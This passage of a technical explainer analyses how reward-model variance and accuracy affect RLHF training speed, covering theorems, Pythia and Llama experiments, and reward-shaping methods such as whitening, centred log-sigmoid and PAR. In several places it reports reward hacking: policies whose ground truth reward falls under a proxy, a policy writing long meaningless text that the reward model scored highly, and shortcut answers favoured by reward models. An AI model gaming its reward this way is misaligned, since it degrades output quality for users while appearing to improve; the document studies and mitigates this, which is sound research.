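The fast half of the theorem holds only if the KL coefficient $\beta$ is small enough, and in this example the limit is about 0.000004. Razin and colleagues used 0.05 in their experiments. That value would hardly slow Crude, but it would stop Exact from ever achieving the gain of 0.5, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.46. Gradient flow never lowers the objective, and expected reward under Exact cannot rise by as much as 0.01, so the divergence can never exceed $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. Low reward variance can therefore limit how far a policy improves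 as well as how fast.

Multiplying Exact's rewards by 100 would fix the problem here, but as with Narrow, an extreme reward for gibberish can make the range of rewards wide while the gaps between the other rewards stay small. If D's reward changes from 0 to −1, Exact remains perfectly accurate and its rewards span half the allowed range, but its reward variance for this policy is still below 0.00001. For a policy that wrote gibberish half the time, the variance would be about 0.25.

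### A different policy can reverse the order

Theorem 3 shows that which of two reward models teaches better can depend on the initial policy. The construction uses two reward models, each of which gives a reward of 1 to a different good output and −1 to everything else. One family of initial policies produces the first good output with at least some fixed probability and the second with probability at most $1/T^2$, and the other family has these reversed. All the policies start with the same expected ground truth reward, so no difference in training time can come from one of them starting out better at the task.

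Suppose a bilingual teacher is equally happy with a good answer in English or Spanish. Both have a ground truth reward of 1, and a wrong answer has −1. An English reward model rewards only the good English answer, and a Spanish one rewards only the good Spanish answer. The initial policy splits its outputs almost evenly between the good English answer and the wrong one, and writes the good Spanish answer once in 10,000 attempts.

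A reward of 1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise has a variance of $4p(1-p)$. For this policy, the variance is 1 under the English reward model and 0.0004 under the Spanish one. Raising the expected ground truth reward from 0 to 0.5 takes 1.2 units of time with the English reward model and about 3,300 with the Spanish one. For a policy that knows Spanish instead, the times are swapped. An accuracy benchmark can't show which reward model to use, because both rank one pair in three correctly, counting a tie as an error when the ground truth has none.

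Exact teaches slowly because its rewards are close together, and the Spanish reward model does so because a good output is rare, so the natural policy gradient helps far more with the Spanish one. It would cut the Spanish reward model's time from 3,300 units to 4.6, compared with 0.55 for the English one. But Exact would still take 223 units, 100 times as long as Crude at 2.2. Razin and colleagues consider the natural gradient impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters.

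### Best-of-N needs only the ranking

In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The proof is short. Let the policy sample $y_1,\dots,y_N$, and let $\hat y$ be the output that the accurate reward model scores highest. The reward model orders these outputs as the ground truth does, so

$$r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,\hat y)=\max_i r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y_i)\;\ge\; r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y'),$$

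where $y'$ is the choice of any other reward model from the same outputs. The inequality holds for every sample, so it also holds on average.

Although Crude works better for policy gradient, Exact works better for best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters and Exact's tiny gaps do no harm. With $N=4$ and the initial policy from the table, Exact achieves an expected ground truth reward of 0.32 and Crude only 0.04. Both select A whenever it is among the four samples, but about two times in three it isn't, and Crude then scores a wrong answer above one whose only fault is jargon.

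The guarantee holds only for a perfectly accurate reward model. Swapping either A and B or C and D in Exact's ranking leaves five of the six pairs correct. The first swap reduces the best-of-4 result from 0.32 to 0.03, but the second barely changes it because the policy almost never writes D. Even when only rankings matter, the effect of an error depends on which outputs the policy produces.

### What the theorems leave open

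Like the 2023 gradient bound, Theorem 1 works in one direction only. For a tabular policy, reward variance does also put a floor under the gradient, but a very low one:

$$\|\nabla V\|^2 \;\ge\; \min_y\pi(y)\cdot\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)].$$

The floor depends on the probability of the policy's rarest output, which for a language model is practically zero.

*MMR1* (2025), which presents a method of choosing training prompts partly by reward variance, includes a theorem in the other direction. After one small step with learning rate $\eta$, the expected gain is at least $\tfrac14\,\eta\, c_{\min}$ times the reward variance. But the theorem assumes most of what needs to be proved, namely that the squared gradient norm is at least $c_{\min}$ times the variance. In the tabular case, the inequality above supports this assumption only with $c_{\min}$ equal to the smallest output probability.

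Sufficient variance and perfect accuracy together don't ensure fast training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that a policy can get stuck on outputs with mediocre rewards for an arbitrarily long time, even when it trains on the ground truth reward. The conditions under which Razin and colleagues can guarantee fast training suggest how easily this happens. There must be a good output with a clearly higher reward than average, and the policy must give very little probability to any other output that scores above average. In the four-output example, that probability would have to be less than $e^{-1900}$. Crude meets this condition only because it gives an above-average reward to A alone.

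The bound on "fast" training in Theorem 2 can also be very large, because it grows with $1/\pi_{\theta(0)}(y^+\mid x)$ and a long text can have a probability far below one in a trillion. A tabular policy would have to raise that text's probability without learning from similar texts, and the proof doesn't cover networks with shared parameters. The slow-training result applies much better to language models, since Theorem 1 holds for any softmax policy, subject to the caveat about $J$.

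Theorems 2 and 3 show that certain reward models exist, but not how common they are. The full version of Theorem 2 applies to almost any pair of accuracies and any way of choosing the test pairs, so at nearly every accuracy level some reward models teach slowly and others quickly. Exact multiplied by 100, for example, is perfectly accurate and teaches as fast as Crude. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently poor teachers, and that accuracy remains desirable because it usually makes reward hacking less likely. If $y^+$ is good but not the best output, a reward model like Crude will quickly bring the policy to $y^+$ and keep it there, while an accurate one can eventually produce a better policy.

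Ordinary training may also be unlikely to produce a reward model like Exact. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Exact's scores imply that people choose A over B only 50.2% of the time. If people clearly preferred A in many such pairs, minimizing the training loss would widen the gap between their scores. Exact is more plausible when the preference data contains few outputs like the policy's own. The theorems don't show how often this happens, because they don't model how developers train reward models.

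## Experiments that separate reward variance from accuracy

The 2025 theorems prove that a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model, but they don't prove that this matters for a real language model trained for a few passes through its prompts. In the same paper, Razin and colleagues trained policies of one to three billion parameters with reward models that differ in both reward variance and accuracy.

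### Seven reward functions for one policy

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, first finetuned on 10,000 demonstrations from the AlpacaFarm dataset. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, stood in for the ground truth. The researchers used it to relabel the UltraFeedback preference pairs, then used 80% of the prompts to train reward models and kept the other 8,284 for reinforcement learning.

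Five reward models were initialized from the finetuned policy and trained on the same prompts with the Bradley-Terry loss. They differed only in the share of prompts with on-policy output pairs, which was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. For those prompts, both outputs came from the initial policy, and ArmoRM chose the better one. The other prompts kept their UltraFeedback outputs, which came from other models.

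A sixth reward model, Squeezed, is perfectly accurate but has low reward variance. It multiplies ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts and leaves the rest unchanged. ArmoRM itself is the seventh reward function.

They trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, using two outputs per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05, and ran each configuration three times. Their software counts a pass over half the prompts as an epoch, so six epochs are three passes over the full set.

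The table describes each reward function under the initial policy. The last column ranks every reward function except the ground truth by how much it increased ground truth reward after one epoch. This ranking follows from the paper's rank correlations, which are consistent with only one order.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by ground truth gain |
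|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 | 3 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 | 2 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 | 1 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 | 4 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 | 6 |
| Squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5 |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |

Squeezed, which misjudges none of the policy's output pairs, came fifth. The four reward models that trained the policy faster each misjudge more than a third of those pairs. The 0% model did worse than Squeezed, despite having almost three times its reward variance.

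### How on-policy pairs raise reward variance

Replacing all the UltraFeedback outputs with on-policy ones doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630. The training loss favors wide gaps between the scores of the outputs in each training pair, but training on UltraFeedback pairs does little to separate the scores of Pythia's own outputs. The first quarter of on-policy pairs raised the variance by 0.124. The last quarter raised it by only 0.014 and lowered off-policy accuracy by ten points.

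On-policy data no longer raised reward variance when Razin and colleagues used a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, and finetuned it on UltraFeedback instead of AlpacaFarm. The five reward models had variances between 0.685 and 0.755, with no trend as the share of on-policy pairs grew. The researchers attribute this to the policy's outputs already being much like those in the preference data. On-policy accuracy still rose, from 0.567 with no on-policy pairs to 0.702 with only on-policy pairs. On-policy data improved accuracy on the policy's outputs in both setups, but it raised reward variance only when those outputs differed from the existing data.

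### What the variance figures measure

Before training, the researchers put all the reward functions on a common scale. They sampled ten outputs for each of 500 prompts, pooled the 5,000 scores, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. The pooled variance is then 1, and it splits into two parts:

$$1 = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{x}\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big).$$

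The table gives reward variance as the share of the total spread that lies between outputs for the same prompt. It is 63% for the 100% model and 26% for ArmoRM. Most of ArmoRM's spread comes from scoring the answers to some prompts higher than the answers to others. Shares as low as ArmoRM's are not unusual. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports about 16% for medical prompts and 18% for science prompts when the reward is the number of points an answer earns on a checklist.

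Differences in average reward between prompts do not affect accuracy, which compares outputs for the same prompt, or the exact policy gradient, since a baseline removes them. They do lower the normalised reward variance. Adding a different random constant to the 100% model's scores for each prompt, with a variance of 1.46 across prompts, would lower its reward variance from 0.630 to 0.256, the same as ArmoRM's. Normalisation would shrink every gap between scores by more than a third, although the reward model would separate the outputs exactly as well as before. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain these constants. Razin and colleagues trained their own five reward models with a small penalty that keeps scores near zero, so part of the contrast with ArmoRM may have nothing to do with how clearly each model separates outputs.

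The normalisation is also why Squeezed has to leave the scores on half the prompts unchanged. If the researchers had multiplied all of ArmoRM's scores by 0.001, dividing by the standard deviation would have restored them. Squeezed's average variance of 0.111 combines about 0.22 on the unchanged prompts with practically zero on the others. A policy that trains with it gets nearly the ordinary ground truth reward on half the prompts and almost no signal on the rest. Squeezed is therefore well suited to testing whether low-variance prompts waste training, but not to testing the effect of a reward model whose gaps are moderately small everywhere. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of squeezed prompts or the factor of 0.001 made no significant difference to the trends.

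### The correlations and what they rest on

The researchers computed the Pearson correlation between each property of the reward models and the gains after one epoch, then repeated the experiment in four variants with Pythia-1B. The combined measure averages reward variance and accuracy, where accuracy covers both on-policy and off-policy pairs.

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and ground truth gain | On-policy accuracy and ground truth gain | Combined measure and ground truth gain |
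|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (main experiment) | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, finetuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Reward variance predicts the gain in proxy reward very well, partly because each reward model has its own scale. If two reward models rank outputs identically but one has wider gaps between its rewards, the same change in the policy produces a larger gain under that model. The ground truth gain doesn't have this problem, because it is measured on the same scale in every run.

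The correlation of 0.834 with the ground truth gain comes from very few points. The calculation seems to leave out the run on the ground truth itself, because some of the paper's rank correlations, such as 0.886, are possible with six reward functions but not with seven. With six points, a standard 95% interval for this correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.98.

A bigger problem is that reward variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999 across the main experiment's five trained reward models, so we can't tell from these five which property matters. Each has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the ground truth gain. Only Squeezed, an artificial reward model, separates the two, and adding it makes the correlation between on-policy accuracy and the gain negative. So the main experiment's evidence that variance predicts training speed and accuracy doesn't depends on this one model.

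In the variants, the correlation between variance and ground truth gain falls to between 0.26 and 0.41, and in the last row on-policy accuracy correlates with the gain more strongly than variance does. Pythia-1B finetuned on UltraFeedback is especially informative because the five trained reward models have similar variances but very different on-policy accuracies. From best to worst teacher, they ranked 75%, 100%, 50%, 25% and 0%, which is nearly the order of their on-policy accuracy. The 0% model had the second-highest variance of all but was the worst teacher, and it came last, behind Squeezed, in all five settings.

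The variant with a different normalisation provides some evidence that small gaps held Squeezed back. The researchers divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, which made this average 1 for every reward model. Squeezed moved up from fifth to third among the same six reward models. This change could be noise, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

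### Why variance and accuracy work together

The natural policy gradient offers a simple reason for the success of the combined measure. For a tabular policy, it changes each output's probability at the rate $\pi(y)A(y)$. If the advantage comes from the proxy reward, the expected ground truth reward rises at the rate

$$\frac{dV_{\mathrm{G}}}{dt}=\sum_y r_{\mathrm{G}}(y)\,\pi(y)A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)=\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_{\mathrm{G}}(y),r_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)\big]=\rho\cdot\mathrm{STD}[r_{\mathrm{G}}]\cdot\mathrm{STD}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}].$$

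Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and ground truth rewards across the policy's outputs for a prompt. The ground truth reward rises quickly only if the proxy both varies and agrees with the ground truth. A product captures this requirement better than the average that Razin and colleagues used, because in a product a high variance can't make up for a correlation of zero.

For normally distributed rewards, the arcsine formula that relates accuracy to noise gives $\rho = \sin\big(\pi(\mathrm{acc}-\tfrac12)\big)$, where $\pi$ is again the usual constant. Multiplying $\rho$ by the proxy's standard deviation gives a rough prediction of each reward model's relative speed in the main experiment.

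| Reward used for training | $\rho$ | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Squeezed, untouched half / squeezed half | 1 / 1 | 0.47 / 0 | 0.24 on average |
| Ground truth | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

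This ranks the 0% model last and ties Squeezed with the 25% model, which is close to what happened. The 50% and 75% models did better relative to the 100% model than predicted. They are more accurate on off-policy outputs, which may have helped once the policy moved away from its starting point.

### When a proxy beats the ground truth

During the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the ground truth reward more than training on the ground truth itself. The gap was even larger for Pythia-1B finetuned on UltraFeedback, where the trained reward models had more than twice the reward variance of the ground truth (0.317). Razin and colleagues attribute the proxy's advantage to its higher reward variance.

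That is probably not the whole explanation. In the idealized calculation, the ground truth should be the fastest teacher by a clear margin, because its perfect correlation with itself outweighs its low variance. The 100% model would need a reward variance of 1.10 to match it, but the normalisation caps the variance at 1.

Another possibility, which the experiments don't test, is that the proxies reward things that are easy for this policy to learn. All five started from the same finetuned model as the policy, so their scores may depend on features that the policy already represents and can shift across many outputs at once. ArmoRM's scores may depend on finer distinctions.

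How reward variance changes during training could also matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that a proxy can train a policy faster than the ground truth even if the proxy's initial reward variance is lower. In the paper's example, the ground truth's variance is higher at first but collapses as the policy settles on a mediocre output, so someone comparing only initial variances would pick the wrong reward function.

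Training on a learned reward can also beat training on the ground truth in mathematics. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares a reward for correct final answers with a learned reward model that also checks the reasoning steps. The policy trained with the learned reward model averaged 41.13% on three benchmarks, compared with 38% for the policy trained with the correctness reward. Step scores can differ between two wrong answers, which would create reward variance where the correctness reward has none. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, however.

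The proxies' early lead in the Pythia experiments did not last. With longer training, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy than when it was trained on the ground truth itself. In some cases it fell, which Razin and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were the most prone to this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a reason why even on-policy preference data can't prevent such a decline. Even with unlimited data, the reward model that best fits the initial policy's outputs is generally no longer the best fit once the policy has changed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its reference rating collapsed over the same steps.

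Policies trained with accurate reward models also usually had a lower KL divergence from the initial policy at the same ground truth reward. An inaccurate reward model changes the policy in ways that increase the divergence without improving the outputs. High reward variance can therefore matter more than accuracy when training time is short, but accuracy becomes more valuable when the policy must stay close to the initial one.

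### Public reward models and six policies

Razin and colleagues tested whether the best reward model depends on the policy, as Theorem 3 allows, by training six policies with each of four public reward models for two epochs. The policies came from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The researchers finetuned those marked "SFT" on UltraFeedback, while Meta had already trained those marked "Instruct" to follow instructions. The table shows the gain in ground truth reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the header.

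| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

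Three reward models each came first for at least one policy. Some margins are too small to mean much, including all of those for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but RM-Tulu-V2-8B's lead with Llama-3.2-1B SFT is much larger than the variation between runs.

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and its own score rose the most for each. Yet it produced the smallest ground truth gain for four of them. Its on-policy accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.68, while the other three reward models scored between 0.70 and 0.76. With Llama-3.2-3B SFT, its own score rose by 0.870 and the ground truth reward by 0.243. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced a larger ground truth gain for the same policy, 0.272, although its own score rose by only 0.418. Choosing the reward model with the highest RewardBench score would have given the best result for four of the six policies, so accuracy was a much better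 guide than variance here.

Some pairs of reward models in these results come close to a controlled comparison. For Pythia-1B, RM-Gemma-2B and RM-Tulu-V2-8B have nearly equal variances (0.549 and 0.544), and the more accurate RM-Tulu-V2-8B gained 0.173, compared with 0.108 for RM-Gemma-2B. When two reward models have equal on-policy accuracy, the one with higher variance does not consistently do better. It did with Llama-3.2-1B SFT, where both had an accuracy of 0.737, but not with Pythia-1B, where both had an accuracy of 0.700. The reward models in each pair also differ in size and training data, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of variance.

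The researchers repeated the comparison with GRPO for the three smallest policies. GRM-Gemma-2-2B remained the best for Pythia-1B, with a gain of 0.131, but GRM-Llama-3.2-3B dropped to last place with 0.067. For Llama-3.2-1B SFT, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead, and all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290. The best reward model can therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the policy.

GRPO is an odd test of reward variance in this setup because the researchers sampled only two outputs per prompt. With two outputs, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both advantages the same fixed size, whether the rewards differ by 1 or by 0.01, so wider score gaps can't produce larger updates. For all three policies, training with RM-Gemma-2B still increased the training reward more than training with the other reward models did. Larger gradients from wider score gaps can't explain that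 lead.

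## Rescaling and reshaping rewards

If a reward model gives a policy's outputs nearly equal scores, developers can multiply the scores by a constant, normalise them or apply a nonlinear function to them without retraining the reward model. Multiplication affects training much less than the change in reward variance suggests. Nonlinear functions have more effect, but two that researchers have proposed for RLHF are designed to lower reward variance among high-scoring outputs.

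### Multiplying every reward

Multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies reward variance by $c^2$. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective becomes

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The factor $c$ in front of the brackets makes each step $c$ times longer, as a higher learning rate would. The KL coefficient inside the brackets shrinks to $\beta/c$. Scaling the rewards therefore changes two settings that developers can change directly.

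The weaker KL penalty can matter. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalty prevented training with Exact (the perfectly accurate reward model with tiny gaps) from ever achieving the desired gain. Multiplying Exact's rewards by 100 would remove this obstacle, but so would lowering $\beta$ to 0.0005.

The longer steps largely disappear under Adam, which updates each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

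Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, and $v$ is a running average of its square. Multiplying every gradient by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $c$, so the step barely changes as long as $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{v}$. But Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used $\epsilon = 0.00001$, a thousand times the usual default, to reproduce an OpenAI summarisation model. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, a gradient of norm 1 has a typical component of 0.000012, about as large as this $\epsilon$. With smaller gradients, $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator and scaling up the rewards lengthens the steps.

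Scaling also doesn't make gradient estimates more reliable, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. Razin and colleagues warn that when reward variance is low, noise may dominate the estimates, and bigger rewards then amplify it. But if the noise comes only from sampling outputs and the baseline is exact, the noise shrinks along with the gaps between rewards, and scaling does no harm. Errors that don't shrink with the gaps are worse. For example, Huang and colleagues found that padding prompts on the left instead of the right shifted a reward model's scores by about 0.0005 on average. Errors of that size are harmless when scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, as theirs did, but they could easily reverse Exact's order for B and C, which differ by 0.0001.

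In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling the rewards did not change the trends in their main results. This is expected from the algebra, because they trained with Adam and had found separately that changing the learning rate or the KL coefficient made no noticeable difference to the trends. They leave open whether more sophisticated rescaling would help, especially with more outputs per prompt. They also suggest training reward models to produce larger reward margins.

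### Whitening and its mixed record

Rescaling has been part of RLHF since its early days. According to Huang and colleagues, the code that Ziegler and colleagues released with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) can "whiten" the rewards in each minibatch. It subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ and adds the mean back:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big).$$

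These are per-token rewards. Each token receives its share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Whitening divides the penalty and the score by the same $\sigma$, so it doesn't change their relative weight, as multiplying the score alone would. PPO then whitens the advantages too, this time without restoring the mean. After that, the overall scale of the rewards barely affects the policy's update, even without Adam.

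Experimental results are mixed on whether any of this helps. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated robots, and that scaling by a constant worked as well as a more elaborate scheme. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), normalising observations and rewards made a dramatic difference for one simulated robot, Humanoid, but hardly any for another, Ant. With language models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO training followed the same pattern with and without reward scaling.

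Huang and colleagues found that whitening the rewards gave slightly worse results. The policy wrote shorter summaries, and the judge, a GPT model, preferred them less often. At equal length, the summaries were about as good as those from training without whitening. The formula may explain why the summaries were shorter. Suppose a 50-token summary gets a score of 4.5 on its last token and there is no KL penalty. Then $\mu$ is 0.09 and $\sigma$ is 0.63, so the second term subtracts about 0.05 from every token's reward. Ten more tokens would lower the total reward by about 0.5, compared with a rescaled score of 7.1.

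The value function may explain why scaling matters more for robots. The 2020 study suggests that before scaling, raw rewards far outweighed the value function's predictions in the advantage estimates. In RLHF, developers often initialize the value function as a copy of the reward model, as Huang and colleagues did, so its predictions are on roughly the right scale from the start. RLOO and GRPO have no value function. The robot results are therefore weak evidence about reward variance.

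### One divisor for all prompts or one for each

*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes two ways of normalising rewards in PPO. Some developers estimate a mean and standard deviation from the initial policy's outputs and keep both fixed throughout training, as Razin and colleagues did. Others whiten each batch, so the divisor changes every time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that statistics from small minibatches are noisy.

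Both methods use one divisor for all the prompts in a batch, so neither changes the prompts' relative influence. Suppose one prompt has two equally likely outputs with rewards of 1 and −1, and another has two with rewards of 0.01 and −0.01. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation of 0.71 gives advantages of ±1.41 for the first prompt and ±0.0141 for the second, which are still a hundred times smaller. Likewise, multiplying all of Squeezed's rewards by 1,000 would restore the squeezed half of the prompts, but the other half's rewards would still be a thousand times larger.

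Dividing each prompt's rewards by that prompt's standard deviation would remove the squeezing completely. In the example, the advantages would be 1 and −1 for both prompts. But this gives the second prompt a hundred times as much weight as before, whether its gap of 0.02 reflects a real difference in quality or an error in the reward model. GRPO normalises this way, so it maximises something other than the average reward.

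### Curves that keep the ranking

A strictly increasing function $f$ leaves the order of the rewards unchanged. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and best-of-N picks the same outputs. Reward variance does change. If a policy's rewards for a prompt lie close to their mean $\mu$, then $f$ is nearly a straight line over that range, and

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \approx f'(\mu)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[r].$$

A curve can thus raise reward variance on some prompts and lower it on others, which a single multiplier can't do.

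It also changes the policy that training is aiming for. With $u=f(r)$ in place of the reward, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards still makes no difference, but bending them does, because it changes the gaps between them.

The sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ and its logarithm are the most important curves for this section. The table gives each curve's slope at several rewards, along with the slope squared, which is approximately the factor by which the curve multiplies reward variance.

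| Reward | Sigmoid: slope | Sigmoid: variance factor | Log-sigmoid: slope | Log-sigmoid: variance factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.011 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.011 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

Applying a sigmoid to rewards centered on 4 leaves them with about 200 times less variance than applying it to equally spread rewards centered on 0. The sigmoid flattens both high and very low rewards, while the log-sigmoid flattens only high ones.

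Both curves need a meaningful zero. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, so a reward of 4 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Without a correction, the curve would speed up or slow down learning on a prompt because of this arbitrary constant. The usual correction, centring, subtracts the score of a reference output for the same prompt.

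Clipping is a cruder transformation that leaves rewards between two bounds unchanged and replaces those outside with the nearest bound. Outputs that score beyond the same bound get the same reward, so clipping can lower accuracy. If all of a policy's outputs score above the upper bound, the variance of their clipped rewards is zero. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* recommends loose bounds because developers can't find the best ones in a few trials.

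### The centred log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived their curve from a definition of the goal. They call an output good if a person would prefer it to a reference output, and they want the policy to sample from the initial policy's outputs on condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ times the probability that $y$ is good. With $\beta=1$, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives this policy if $u$ is the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that means

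$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Other values of $\beta$ only change how strongly the policy favours good outputs.

Suppose people prefer one output to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw rewards and $\beta=1$, training aims to make the ratio of the second output's probability to the first's about 10 times what it was under the initial policy. With the transformed reward, this factor is only 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between the two outputs, and that a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

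They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO to be helpful or harmless. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the initial policy's rewards for the prompt, so most outputs started on the steeper part of the curve. For harmlessness, it was the reward for a stock refusal. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence from the initial policy, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. Very high and very low rewards became rarer. The policy also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

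Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Centring alone changed nothing, as expected from the formula for $\pi^*$, and the log-sigmoid without centring made the results worse. Wang and colleagues ran every configuration until it converged, so these results describe the end of training and don't show that the transformation makes training faster.

The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one output beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have equal sums. The sum of the transformed rewards corresponds to the probability of being good in both respects, which is 1.8 times as high for the balanced output. Best-of-N choices can therefore change with several rewards, even though the transformation preserves each reward's ranking of outputs.

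### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid itself. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples $M$ reference outputs from the initial policy and sets the reward to

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^m)\big).$$

The reshaped reward is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new output to a reference output from the initial policy, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Training starts from the initial policy, so the differences in reward between new and reference outputs are near zero at first, where the sigmoid is steepest. In the experiments, one reference output worked about as well as ten.

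Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch. The table shows the results. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which DeepSeek-V3 preferred the trained policy's answer to the initial policy's, adjusted for length. The MT-Bench score is out of 10.

| Reward used for training | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
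| None (initial policy) | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Mean and standard deviation normalised | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

With the raw reward, the policy learned to write long, often meaningless text that the reward model scored highly. Normalising and clipping used running statistics, so their scale and bounds moved with the policy's rewards, and neither method prevented this collapse.

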